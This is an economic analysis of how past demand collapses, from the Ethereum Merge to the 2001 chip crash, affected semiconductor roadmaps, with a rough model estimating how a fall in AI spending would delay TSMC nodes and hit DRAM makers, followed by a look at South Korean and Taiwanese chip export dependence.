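The cryptocurrency network Ethereum relied on proof of work until September 2022. Under this system, miners' computers guessed at the answer to a puzzle, and whoever found one first added the next batch of transactions and earned new ether, the network's currency. Each guess required reading scattered parts of a file of several gigabytes, so fast memory mattered more than fast arithmetic. GPUs had that memory and could make many guesses at once. Most miners used high-end GPUs, though a few used a specialized machine that Bitmain launched in July 2022, according to *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022).

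In mid-September 2022, the Merge switched Ethereum to proof of stake, which ended the mining of ether. Owners of ether now put up a deposit, and the software picks one of them at random to add the next transactions. Anyone who cheats loses part of the deposit. A faster computer doesn't improve the odds of being picked, so an ordinary PC is enough. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) estimates that about 20 million GPUs were mining ether before the switch.

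Chipmakers had plenty of warning about Ethereum's switch. Nvidia told investors in May 2021 that it might reduce demand for new GPUs and bring more used ones onto the market, as The Block's *Nvidia* (2021) reported. But Ethereum's developers had postponed the switch before, so nobody could plan around a firm date until shortly before it happened.

### How many cards miners bought

Miners bought gaming cards through the same shops as gamers, so their share of sales is uncertain. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, estimated that miners and speculators took 25% of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* puts this at roughly 700,000 high-end and midrange cards, worth about $500 million. The 25% probably leaves out cheap cards, because 700,000 would be only 6% of all cards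 sold in an average quarter that year. TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in just over one year* gives GPU sales of $51.8 billion in 2021 at an average of $1,056 each, which implies about 12 million cards a quarter.

In a second estimate, Bitpro Consulting put miners' spending on GPUs at $15 billion over 18 months, or perhaps 10% of supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. At the 2021 rate, total sales over 18 months would have been $77.7 billion, so miners' share by value would have been 19%. Harper gives the highest figure, 30%, in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, but he seems to divide the value of all the cards then mining by a single year's sales. A share of 10 to 20% during the boom looks reasonable, and gamers bought most of the rest.

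Nvidia's accounts don't show how much cryptocurrency mining added to its sales. In fiscal 2022 the company earned $550 million, about 2% of its revenue, from cards made for miners, and almost nothing from them the next year. Those figures exclude the gaming cards that miners bought. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Review* (2023) calls it difficult to estimate mining's effect "with any reasonable degree of precision."

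### Why prices fell by more than half

Graphics card prices fell mostly before the Merge. Harper found that prices for the RTX 3070 and 3080 fell 60% between August 2021 and August 2022, and the price of the RTX 3090 fell 61%. Chip shortages were easing, the price of ether had crashed in May 2022, and many miners sold their cards early. Harper's middle forecast was a further 25% fall over the rest of the year. *Graphics Card Prices Tank in China Weeks After Ethereum Merge* (Young, 2022) reports that prices for the most expensive cards in China had dropped almost 40% by late September.

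That is a large fall to follow from the loss of a buyer with 10 to 20% of sales. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, an academic paper, suggests an explanation: miners set the price of some cards, while people with other uses for a GPU set the price of the rest. Leaving out electricity, a miner would pay at most:

highest price = a × E × H × T

Here a is the amount of ether the network pays per unit of computing, E the price of ether, H the card's mining speed, and T the time the miner expects to use it. If the price of ether halves, the most a miner will pay for the card also halves. Card prices in August 2022 roughly fit this account. TechSpot found the RTX 3080 and 3090 selling well below their list prices, while the cheaper RTX 3050 was still expensive.

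AI companies have a similar influence on DRAM prices, so a cut in their orders could lower those prices by a much larger percentage.

### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell for two quarters and then began to recover. The April and October 2022 figures below are calculated from growth rates Nvidia reported.

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | $3.6 billion |
| July 2022 | $2.0 billion |
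| October 2022 | $1.6 billion |
| January 2023 | $1.8 billion |
| October 2023 | $2.9 billion |

The steepest fall came in the quarter before the Merge. NVIDIA (2022) blamed the economy and announced about $1.32 billion of charges that quarter, mainly for inventory. By the end of the fiscal year, inventory charges had reached $2.17 billion, of which $1.04 billion was for products in stock and $1.13 billion was for supplier orders it no longer needed. These charges overstate the cost of losing miners because they also covered data center chips, especially ones meant for China.

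Nvidia had played down cryptocurrency mining before. In May 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that mining had driven a significant part of Nvidia's gaming growth in fiscal 2018 and that the company hadn't told investors (SEC, 2022). Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. But the economy must also explain part of the 2022 slump, because phone and PC makers were cutting their memory orders at the same time.

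### Where the cards went, and what came next

Few of the cards moved to other cryptocurrencies. Ethan Vera of Luxor, a mining company, thought that as much as 90% of Ethereum's network would have no further use in mining, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the Merge*. Harper, who drew on Luxor's data, expected about 16% of the hardware to move. DSHR's Blog argues that most of the electricity went to Bitcoin mining, but the graphics cards did not, because Bitcoin miners use specialized machines. Some industrial miners could rent out their GPUs for other computing. Other owners had to sell or scrap theirs, and Young reports that gamers were wary of used mining cards.

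Nvidia's next generation arrived on schedule anyway. The company unveiled the RTX 40 series less than a week after the Merge, two years after the RTX 30 series, and moved its gaming chips from Samsung's 8-nanometer process to a more advanced one at TSMC. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results* reports that Nvidia still planned to increase its operating expenses by more than 30% that year. It could afford to because data center revenue rose 41%, which kept total revenue flat. The first RTX 40 cards were expensive, and cheaper models followed during 2023, so leftover stock may have delayed the cards most gamers could afford.

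There is no sign that the Merge delayed a foundry node either. Miners had bought cards made on existing processes, and Apple was the first customer for TSMC's next node, N3.

### The smaller mining slump of 2018

Mining had already caused a slump in 2018, when cryptocurrency prices fell and left shops with too many midrange cards from Nvidia's Pascal generation. In January 2019, Nvidia cut its revenue forecast for the quarter from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion (NVIDIA, 2019). Gaming revenue that quarter was 45% lower than a year earlier, PCGamesInsider reports, although it rose 13% over the full fiscal year. Weak demand in China also contributed to the slump.

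This slump did delay some products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told shareholders in a letter that the company had put off increasing production of several new products, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia suffers extraordinary, unusually turbulent and disappointing quarter*. Finance Magnates' *Nvidia Cuts Q4 Revenue Forecast by $500 Million, Shares Plunge* reports that Nvidia waited so that the old cards could sell. The new cards were ready, so Nvidia wasn't short of money to develop them, and its next family still came out in 2020.

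Unsold accelerators could hold back new accelerators in the same way. They would hold back gaming cards much less, because data center accelerators usually have no display output and need a special board or server.

### The collapse of internet and telecom spending in 2001

Chip sales rose 37% in 2000, to $204 billion, while companies were building internet and telephone networks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, had forecast a further 22% rise for 2001, according to CIOL's *Chip sales continue four-month slide*. Sales instead fell 32%, to about $139 billion. CIOL's *Global chip sales to recover in 2002* notes that this was roughly twice the previous worst fall, in 1985.

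Even when the slump was well under way, forecasters underestimated it. In June, The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001) listed forecasts of a fall of between 12% and 17%. Forecasting was difficult partly because nobody knew how many unused chips customers were holding. Computerworld's *Semiconductor sales down 10.2 percent in April* quotes one observer who thought the PC industry was "in pretty good shape" but was waiting to learn about inventories at communications companies. By August, monthly sales were 42% lower than a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Semiconductor Sales Down* (2001). Sales stopped falling in the last quarter. DRAM prices dropped by around 90% between mid-2000 and late 2001, so people who still wanted a PC got memory very cheaply.

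Chipmakers' spending on tools fell even more than their sales did. Semiconductor Digest (2002) reports that sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 41%, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion. But a chipmaker can cut its tool budget sharply without giving up the next node. If half of the budget adds capacity and half converts existing lines to a newer process, the company can halve the budget by not expanding and still continue the conversion.

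The dates of the next nodes suggest that large chipmakers did something like this. Intel sold its first 130-nanometer processors in 2001, followed by 90-nanometer ones in early 2004, 65-nanometer ones around the start of 2006 and 45-nanometer ones in late 2007. The usual gap of about two years between nodes grew to about two and a half, then returned to two. The crash may not have caused even that delay, because Intel's engineers were struggling with current leakage in the 90-nanometer transistors. TSMC introduced its 90-nanometer process in 2004 and its 65-nanometer process in 2006.

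Intel also spent more on factories and equipment in 2001 than in 2000. It had profits from earlier years and expected the PC market to recover. This fits the idea that expected orders matter more to a roadmap than current revenue. Telecom companies had bought many chips, but PC processors did more to justify new nodes, much as Apple's phone chips later did at TSMC.

### The memory downturn of 2022 and 2023

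In the third case, memory makers lost demand from phones and PCs, which had long been their main market. SK hynix (2022) reported that its revenue fell 20.5% and its operating profit 60.5% between the second and third quarters of 2022. Memory prices fell 20% in the third quarter, according to Yole Group.

SK Hynix responded by cutting its planned investment for 2023 by more than half and making fewer of its less profitable products. Daum's *SK hynix to halve capex '23 with Q3 income off over 60%* reports that an executive compared the cut to the one during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and said that "migration", presumably to newer manufacturing processes, might be delayed. Micron planned to cut investment by more than 30%. Samsung held out longest, keeping its total capital spending roughly level and announcing a cut in memory production only in April 2023.

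The downturn delayed at least one generation of DRAM. Micron slowed the introduction of its newest process and moved the next one, 1-gamma, from 2024 to 2025. Of the delays in these cases, this one has the clearest link to lost demand. Buyers got cheap memory in 2023, but the cuts hurt them later, when the AI boom brought shortages.

SK Hynix seems to have spared HBM from its investment cuts, though its October statement didn't promise to and only named HBM3 and DDR5 as technologies in which the company led. A few months later it said it would keep reducing investment while "prioritizing markets with high growth potential", according to TechPowerUp. It began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022 and the next version, HBM3E, in March 2024. That 21-month gap was slightly shorter than the 23 months between HBM3 and the version before it. SK Hynix still lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of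 2023, but it credited high-performance memory with helping its recovery, according to GFreeman's *SK hynix Reports Third Quarter 2023 Financial Results*.

Memory makers therefore protected the product for which demand was still growing. If AI companies cut their orders, HBM would be the obvious place to cut spending. Memory makers might keep investing in ordinary DRAM, but only if phone and PC makers were buying more by then.

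### How an AI slowdown would differ

The figures for AI in the last column are for 2025 and 2026.

| | Ethereum mining, 2022 | Internet and telecom, 2001 | Phone and PC memory, 2022–23 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the demand or its fall | 10–20% of graphics card sales in the boom | World chip sales fell 32% | SK Hynix's revenue fell 20.5% in one quarter | About two-fifths of TSMC's revenue and nearly all HBM |
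| Warning | At least 16 months, but no firm date | Almost none | Little | Depends on the cause |
| Main buyers left | Gamers and data centers | PC makers | Server companies | Phone, PC and ordinary server makers |
| Next generation | On time | At most about half a year late | About a year late at Micron | |

AI companies pay for much more of the roadmap than cryptocurrency miners did. Without miners, Nvidia would still have designed its gaming cards, and Samsung would still have had the process to make them. At TSMC, most of the recent growth in revenue has come from AI. An AI slowdown would therefore hurt future nodes more than the loss of mining demand did, though it would affect the number of fabs more than the basic transistor, which Apple also wants.

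An AI slowdown would also be harder to offset than Nvidia's gaming slump was. Nvidia's data center sales were growing fast enough to replace the lost gaming sales, but TSMC has no other market that could replace AI so quickly. Phones bring in only about a fifth of its revenue, and even if memory became cheaper, phone sales probably wouldn't recover within a few months.

Announcing an end date, by contrast, seems to help little. Nvidia had warned investors about the Merge and still ended up with far too many chips, and card prices fell mostly before the date arrived. Even with 16 months of notice, TSMC would already have started building some fabs, because a fab takes longer than that to build. Several years of notice might help if chipmakers believed it. With less notice, or if chipmakers doubted it, a scheduled slowdown could look much like a sudden one, because customers would start cutting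 orders and selling stock as soon as they expected it.

If AI demand slowed, Nvidia's contracts could at first reduce its suppliers' losses. If Nvidia honored them, TSMC and the memory makers would have more time to find other customers. In fiscal 2023, Nvidia wrote off $1.13 billion on orders it no longer needed. Failing to use 5% of its $390 billion in current commitments would cost it $19.5 billion. If it renegotiated the contracts, those losses would shift to the companies that build the fabs.

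### A late node or a missing manufacturer

A downturn can reduce the number of companies able to make the most advanced chips without delaying the chips themselves. Roughly two dozen companies made chips at 130 nanometers in the early 2000s. Only three, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, now compete for the most advanced logic. Rising costs drove many of the others out, and weak sales made those costs harder to bear. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, then a foundry for AMD, stopped developing its 7-nanometer process because it would cost too much. AMD moved its orders to TSMC, which began volume production at 7 nanometers that same year, so AMD's customers still got their 7-nanometer chips.

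The same pattern is clearer in memory chips. Toshiba left the ordinary DRAM business after the 2001 crash. The German company Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, as did Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. DRAM kept improving, but three companies ended up with most of the market.

When a new node is late, people who buy phones and PCs get somewhat less speed or battery life until it arrives. The loss of a manufacturer can raise prices for many years, and it's hard to reverse because a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars and engineers with recent experience.

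Having fewer chipmakers at the leading edge also makes later delays more likely. In 2001 a chipmaker that postponed a node risked losing customers to several rivals. TSMC now has only two, Samsung and Intel, so it would risk less by postponing A14. A fall in AI orders would threaten those two more than TSMC, because they depend partly on demand that TSMC can't meet to win large customers. An AI slowdown could therefore leave A14 close to schedule while Samsung or Intel gives up on its equivalent. Phone makers would notice the reduced competition only when they negotiated prices for the node after A14.

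## Estimating what a fall in AI spending would do to chip roadmaps

TSMC could pay for its next node even if AI companies cancelled most of their orders. But it might not want to, because it would have to earn back the cost from customers still buying in the 2030s. The rough model below separates what TSMC could afford from what it would probably choose to spend. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

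### How the model works

1. Choose the shock. AI companies supply a share a of TSMC's revenue R, and they cut their orders by a fraction s. The lost revenue is L = a × s × R.
2. Add back what TSMC resells. Other customers take a fraction q of the freed capacity and pay a fraction p of the AI price, so revenue becomes R′ = R − L + (q × p × L).
3. Subtract costs. TSMC keeps a fraction m of each dollar after production costs and tax, and it has fixed costs and dividends of F. The most it can spend on research and fabs out of current income is M = (m × R′) − F.
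4. Allow for caution. TSMC normally spends a fraction h of its revenue on research and fabs, so its likely spending S is the smaller of M and h × R′.
5. Convert the shortfall into delay. If staying on schedule costs N a year and nodes normally come T years apart, delay = T × (N ÷ S − 1). If S is at least as large as N, there is no delay.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R, yearly revenue | $176 billion | Three reported quarters of 2026 and the midpoint of fourth-quarter guidance |
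| a, AI's share | 0.40 | The earlier estimate for AI data centers |
| m, kept from each dollar | 0.72 | Accounts for the first half of 2026 |
| F, fixed costs and dividends | $27 billion | The same accounts and the 2026 dividend |
| h, normal share spent | 0.36 | About 30% on fabs and 6% on research |
| N, yearly cost of staying on schedule | $50 billion | TSMC's total for fabs and research in 2025 |
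| T, gap between nodes | 3 years | Recent and planned nodes |

The values of m and F come from TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Production costs other than staff and depreciation, such as materials and power, were about 13 cents per dollar of revenue. Tax was about 17% of profit, so an extra dollar of revenue leaves about 72 cents. F is roughly $7 billion a year for staff and overhead, after tax relief, plus $20 billion in dividends.

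As a check, these values imply that TSMC had $51.3 billion available for research, fabs and dividends in the first half of 2026. Its operating cash flow and research spending together came to $51.4 billion. The match is partly luck, because customers don't pay evenly through the year.

F leaves out depreciation, which spreads the cost of a tool over the years TSMC uses it. TSMC has already paid for the tool, so depreciation lowers its reported profit but not the cash it has left to spend.

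N is the weakest input. In 2025 TSMC launched N2 and worked on A16 and A14, but it also spent heavily on packaging and on extra capacity at older nodes. A company that only wanted to keep its roadmap on schedule could probably spend less than $50 billion a year.

### Four cases for TSMC

In the first case, AI spending stays at its 2026 level for two years and then grows again. In the second, it halves for two years, and other customers take 40% of the freed capacity at 70% of the price. In the third, it never rises above its 2026 level. In the fourth, it falls by 90% and stays there. That would free far more capacity at once, so other customers take only 30% of it, at 60% of the price. The money columns are in billions of dollars a year.

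| AI spending | Lost | Resold | Revenue left | Could spend | Would probably spend | Delay to the next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 0 | 0 | 176 | 100 | 63 | None |
| Halves for two years | 35 | 10 | 151 | 81 | 54 | None |
| Capped for good | 0 | 0 | 176 | 100 | 63 | None at first |
| Nearly ends | 63 | 11 | 124 | 62 | 45 | About 4 months |

If AI spending stopped growing, TSMC would cancel new fabs well before it postponed a node. At 30% of revenue, it would spend about $53 billion a year on fabs. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* gives much higher forecasts for 2027: $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against an average forecast of $75 billion. Toolmakers and construction companies would lose orders for the cancelled fabs, but phone makers would still get the A14 node.

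If the number of AI chips in use stopped growing, spending on them would fall rather than stay flat. Suppose AI companies double their stock of chips in a year, so that half of the chips are new, and each chip lasts five years. Once the stock stops growing, they need to replace only a fifth of it each year, so their purchases fall by 60%. The fall would be even larger at first, because most of the chips would be too new to replace. A limit that held the world's AI computing steady could therefore hurt TSMC more than the second case would.

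In the second case, spending recovers after two years, but a fab takes two to three years to build, so the danger is that TSMC mistimes its construction. It would have to decide near the bottom of the slump whether to keep building, before it could see a recovery. If it stopped, the node could still arrive on time but with too few wafers, and phone makers would again have to compete with AI companies for them.

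A permanent cap would delay later nodes but not the first ones. Suppose each new node costs 20% more per year than the one before. Staying on schedule would then cost $50 billion a year in 2027–2029, $60 billion a year in the next three years, and $72 billion and $86 billion a year in the two three-year periods after that. If TSMC's revenue stayed at $176 billion a year, it would normally spend $63 billion of that. The first two nodes would arrive on time, the third about five months late and the fourth about 13 months late. If TSMC's other business grew by 3% a year, the third node would be almost on time and the fourth less than six months late.

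The effect also depends on the type of cap. If it limited total computing power, AI companies could do the same work with fewer wafers each time they moved to a better node. A14 is denser than N2, for example, so the same circuitry needs about a sixth less silicon. TSMC's AI revenue would then shrink unless it raised its prices.

### TSMC without its HPC platform

The model depends on the estimate that AI supplies 40% of TSMC's revenue. A harsher test doesn't need that estimate because it removes all revenue from the HPC platform, including PC, console and ordinary server chips. The fourth-quarter figures below use the midpoint of TSMC's guidance and assume that HPC's share of revenue stays at 68%.

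| 2026 | Revenue | HPC share | Revenue outside HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $35.9 billion | 61% | $14.0 billion |
| Second quarter | $40.2 billion | 66% | $13.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $46.7 billion | 68% | $15.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $53.3 billion | 68% | $17.1 billion |
| Year | $176 billion | 66% | about $60 billion |

In 2021, TSMC's revenue was $56.8 billion, of which it spent about $4.5 billion on research and $30.0 billion on fabs and tools. With that income it was expanding N5, preparing N3 and developing N2. Phones, cars and the other platforms outside HPC now bring in slightly more than the entire company did then, so TSMC would still be a large company without AI customers.

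The $60 billion is a low estimate of what TSMC would keep, because AI companies don't buy the chips in PCs and consoles, and other customers would take at least some of the capacity that AI gave up. If AI supplies 40% of revenue, the rest comes to about $106 billion before TSMC resells any of that capacity. Revenue could fall below these figures if the same slump reduced phone sales, or if TSMC had to cut its prices to fill its fabs.

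However, the comparison with 2021 is too optimistic, because a dollar now pays for less of a node. TSMC increased its research spending from NT$204 billion in 2024 to NT$246 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it spent about 20% more than a year earlier. At that rate, its research costs about $9 billion a year, twice as much as in 2021. Each unit of capacity also costs more to build at every new node.

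TSMC also owns far more factory space than it did in 2021. Its depreciation in the second quarter of 2026 was NT$196 billion, a rate of about $25 billion a year. On revenue of $60 billion, production costs would be about $8 billion, staff and overhead $15 billion, research $9 billion and depreciation $25 billion. That would leave an operating profit of $3 billion, or 5% of revenue, compared with 41% in 2021.

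TSMC will have more depreciation to record. At the end of June, it had another NT$1.03 trillion (about $33 billion) of equipment and buildings under installation or construction. Depreciating all of that over five years would add $6.5 billion a year in expenses and turn the small profit into a loss.

On $60 billion of revenue, TSMC could spend $16 billion a year on research and fabs after paying its usual dividend, which is $34 billion short of N. Over three years the gap would be about $101 billion. Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment company, puts TSMC's cash after subtracting debt at $93.6 billion in September 2026. So even in this extreme case, TSMC's savings could cover nearly all of the gap for one more node. But TSMC could spend them only once, and shareholders might not agree to it.

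### Nodes already paid for and nodes still undecided

A fall in AI spending in 2027 couldn't undo work TSMC had already finished, so the harm to each node would depend on how far along it was.

| Node | What TSMC has done | What it can still change | Likely effect of a large fall in AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Developed it and begun volume production | How many more fabs to fill | Fewer wafers, but no delay |
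| A16 | Made it ready for production | How much capacity to install | A small or late ramp, since it mainly suits AI and HPC |
| A14 | Done much of the development | Size and timing of the first fabs | A slower ramp, perhaps a short delay |
| A13 and A12 | Announced both for 2029 | Most of the spending | A12 more exposed than A13 |
| Nodes after the A14 family | Early research | Nearly everything | Longer gaps between nodes |

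A14 is further along than its 2028 date suggests. On TSMC's July call, Wei said test chips resembling real products were reaching close to 90% of the intended transistor performance. Yield was also close to 90% on 256-megabit test blocks of SRAM, the memory built into processors. Customers had begun sending in finished designs. If TSMC dropped A14 now, it would lose this work and save mainly the cost of the fabs.

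AI demand has changed TSMC's plans for those fabs more than its other plans. According to Shanghai Metals Market, the company is trying to build and equip about 20 at once, up from the four or five it used to have under construction. Some are too far along to be worth stopping. 张 reports that workers have finished the second Arizona fab and are moving in its tools, with production due in the third quarter of 2027.

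TSMC could save a lot by stopping work on other sites before the tools arrive. In June 2026 it valued its machinery at NT$2.27 trillion and its buildings, including cleanrooms, at NT$0.94 trillion. Machinery depreciates faster, so its share of the original cost must be even larger. Keeping the empty buildings would be a fairly cheap way for TSMC to retain the option of expanding later.

Customers have paid TSMC to hold capacity for them, but not enough to cover the risk. These payments stood at NT$234 billion (about $7.4 billion) in June, or 12% of the 2026 capital budget. The long-term part had more than doubled in six months, which suggests customers are reserving capacity further ahead. But TSMC and each customer still have to agree whether to refund the money or count it toward the customer's bills.

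Nodes planned for the 2030s have no such protection. If a node takes five to seven years to develop and ramp, one due in 2033 needs heavy investment between 2026 and 2028, and most of its fabs would be built after that. An AI slump in those years would come while TSMC was deciding how ambitious to make the node. TSMC could also keep the date but choose a cheaper design with a smaller improvement. Buyers would then miss out on some speed or battery life, even though the roadmap seemed to be on time.

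### Why SK Hynix depends more on DRAM prices

A fall in AI spending would hurt SK Hynix in a different way, because the price of ordinary DRAM matters more to it than the volume of HBM it sells. Suppose the company earns 100 from DRAM, 30 of it from HBM and 70 from ordinary memory. If both kinds earn about the same per wafer, this split matches HBM's share of its wafers. Now suppose HBM customers halve their orders.

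| What happens next | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freed wafers stand idle | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| SK Hynix moves them to ordinary DRAM at the old price | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| It moves them and the DRAM price halves | 42.5 | 15 | 57.5 |
| It moves them and the price falls to 1/4.5 of its level | 19 | 15 | 34 |

SK Hynix would lose at most 15 if its HBM orders halved, even if it left the freed wafers unused, and 42.5 if the DRAM price halved. The change in the last row would roughly reverse the rise in average DRAM prices over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

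Profit would fall by a larger percentage than revenue. If SK Hynix had the 86% gross margin that Wei envied at an unnamed memory company, producing the memory would cost 14 out of revenue of 100. Gross profit would drop from 86 to 43.5 if the price halved, and to 20 in the last row. HBM contracts would limit the fall at first, but buyers would demand lower prices at renewal.

The DRAM roadmap is therefore more exposed than TSMC's. As in 2022 and 2023, low prices could lead memory makers to cut investment and delay their next process, though they have earned far more since then and could better withstand a downturn. A larger price fall would help phone and PC buyers more, but it would also leave less money for developing the next generation of memory.

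### What central banks, the IMF and chipmakers expect

Several financial institutions have published scenarios in which the AI boom ends badly. These scenarios estimate effects on the whole economy, so anyone using them to study chip roadmaps has to translate their assumptions into chip orders.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the most specific estimate in October 2026. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes a sharp fall in AI investment after companies are disappointed by AI's effect on productivity or profits. In this scenario, share prices then fall steeply, and by 2028 world output is 1.1% lower than it would otherwise have been and US output 1.8% lower. The IMF's Petya Koeva Brooks thought even this was unlikely to push growth down to the level of a global recession.

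A slump of that size would reduce sales of phones and PCs, so TSMC would find fewer buyers for its freed wafers. The effect would probably be much smaller than the effect of expensive memory, which helped cut phone and PC shipments by about 14% in 2026. Countries that make the chips would suffer more than average. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) lists South Korea among the suppliers of AI hardware whose growth forecasts the IMF had just raised. Korea's main share index fell 5.5% on the day the IMF published its report, as investors sold AI shares across Asia, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year* (2026). The IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the scenario is worse than slower growth in that demand.

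The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which advises the world's central banks, worries more about where the money comes from. Shivam (2026), in *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*, reports the BIS's estimate that the five largest cloud companies would spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings and free cash flow could cover. Each company keeps spending because it expects only a few winners. In the BIS's adverse scenarios, the industry invests more than it gets back. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) adds that weak returns could suddenly cut off financing and cause a long "investment bust". For TSMC, a long bust would look more like the fourth case than the second.

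In November the European Central Bank (ECB) compared the AI boom to the dotcom and subprime bubbles. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that don't appear on the big technology companies' balance sheets. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* identifies the trigger as over-optimistic profit forecasts, which record borrowing makes more dangerous. Commitments on this scale could keep chip orders coming for a while after enthusiasm faded. They could also fail together, and the IMF's Jason Wu warned that promised future revenue "may not materialize".

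Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, see less danger in the near term. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, they calculate that new data centers could soon add about as much to US output through the services they sell as companies have added by building them, if the centers stay busy and prices hold up. They also warn that AI companies have to replace their equipment often and can't be sure of future demand. Frequent replacement gives chipmakers some steady business even without growth, but AI companies short of cash can keep their old chips for another year.

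Chipmakers have published nothing like a bust scenario. In July, Wei said he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but added, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." According to Hargreaves Lansdown, TSMC's management thinks its forecast for AI chip demand will probably prove too low. Hargreaves Lansdown itself believes the company can comfortably fund its expansion. Wei also said TSMC doesn't lend to or invest in the companies that buy its customers' chips. In a bust, it would therefore lose orders but not loans. Even so, its ten largest customers accounted for 84% of the money customers owed it in June, so a problem at one or two of them would matter.

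### Starving the roadmap or returning to the old pace

An AI slump could plausibly affect chip roadmaps in two ways. One is that chipmakers would have too little money and incentive to keep developing new nodes quickly. Each node costs more than the last, phone makers can't fill 20 new fabs, and a company with idle factories and thin profits has little reason to hurry. The other is that the industry would return to roughly its pace before the boom. TSMC developed N3 and N2 when it had a third of its present revenue, and after a slump it would also have plenty of modern capacity that AI customers had paid for.

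Idle capacity could even make the next node cheaper. TSMC's recent nodes share 85 to 90% of their tools, and A14 uses the second generation of N2's transistor. If orders for N2 collapsed, TSMC could probably move many idle tools to A14 instead of buying new ones. It would also need fewer new buildings.

Each row below changes only one assumption in the fourth case, in which AI spending nearly ends, to show how much the result depends on it.

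| Change to the fourth case | Delay to the next node |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| AI supplies 60% of TSMC's revenue, not 40% | 15 months |
| Nobody buys the freed capacity | 8 months |
| TSMC cuts all its other prices by 10% | 8 months |
| Staying on schedule costs $65 billion a year, not $50 billion | 16 months |
| Reused tools lower that cost to $30 billion | None |
| TSMC spends 25% of its revenue, not 36% | 22 months |
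| TSMC spends 45% of its revenue | None |

For A14, a return to the old pace looks more likely than starvation. TSMC has done much of the development, Apple wants the node, and TSMC has enough savings to cover a few bad years. The case for starvation is stronger for DRAM and for nodes due after about 2033, but it depends on a permanent slump, which would outlast TSMC's savings.

Resale and prices matter less than the share of revenue TSMC is willing to spend on research and fabs, which depends on what it expects. In 2021, when it was confident of growth, it spent about 61%. Suppose revenue fell to the lower bound of $60 billion. If TSMC thought the slump was temporary, suspended its dividend and again spent about 60%, the next node would be about 14 months late. If it thought AI customers had left permanently and spent its usual 36%, the node would be nearly four years late.

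## Identifying who would resist or support limits on AI chips

The companies and governments that would lose most from a limit on AI chips already know it, and they have ways to object. Most of the people who would gain are buyers who want a cheaper phone or PC, and nobody has organized them. But those with more to lose won't always object more. Some governments have restricted chip sales that earned their companies a lot of money, and some chipmakers might prefer steady orders to a boom followed by a bust.

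### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea became far more dependent on chips in one year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months* (2025) puts chip exports in November 2025 at $17.3 billion, or 28% of all exports. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record* puts them at $63.0 billion, or 52%, in November 2026. That is more than South Korea's total exports a year earlier.

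Taiwan depends even more on electronics, but more of its income comes from finished equipment. The table uses finance ministry figures reported by 何 (2026) in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*. The growth forecasts come from the Bank of Korea, reported in The Korea Times' *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (2026), and Taiwan's statistics agency, reported in The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate* (2026).

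| | South Korea, November 2026 | Taiwan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total exports | $121.6 billion | $96.8 billion |
| Chips | $63.0 billion (52%) | $31.2 billion (32%) |
| Computers and related equipment | $7.1 billion (6%) | $47.6 billion (49%) |
| Expected growth in 2026 | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Expected growth in 2027 | 4.1% | 6.5% |

Taiwan's equipment category includes AI servers, which companies such as Foxconn assemble, along with other communications and audiovisual products. South Korea's computer exports, by contrast, rose 410% in a year mainly because of data-center demand for solid-state drives, according to Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026).

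South Korea's other industries are doing fairly well too. Exports other than chips rose 35%. Computers account for more than a third of that increase, but exports excluding both chips and computers still grew by about 22%.

High memory prices probably explain most of the growth in South Korean chip exports. The trade ministry doesn't separate price from volume, as Soha points out, but worldwide DRAM revenue has grown almost entirely because of higher prices. South Korea's interests therefore conflict with those of phone and PC makers, who pay these prices.

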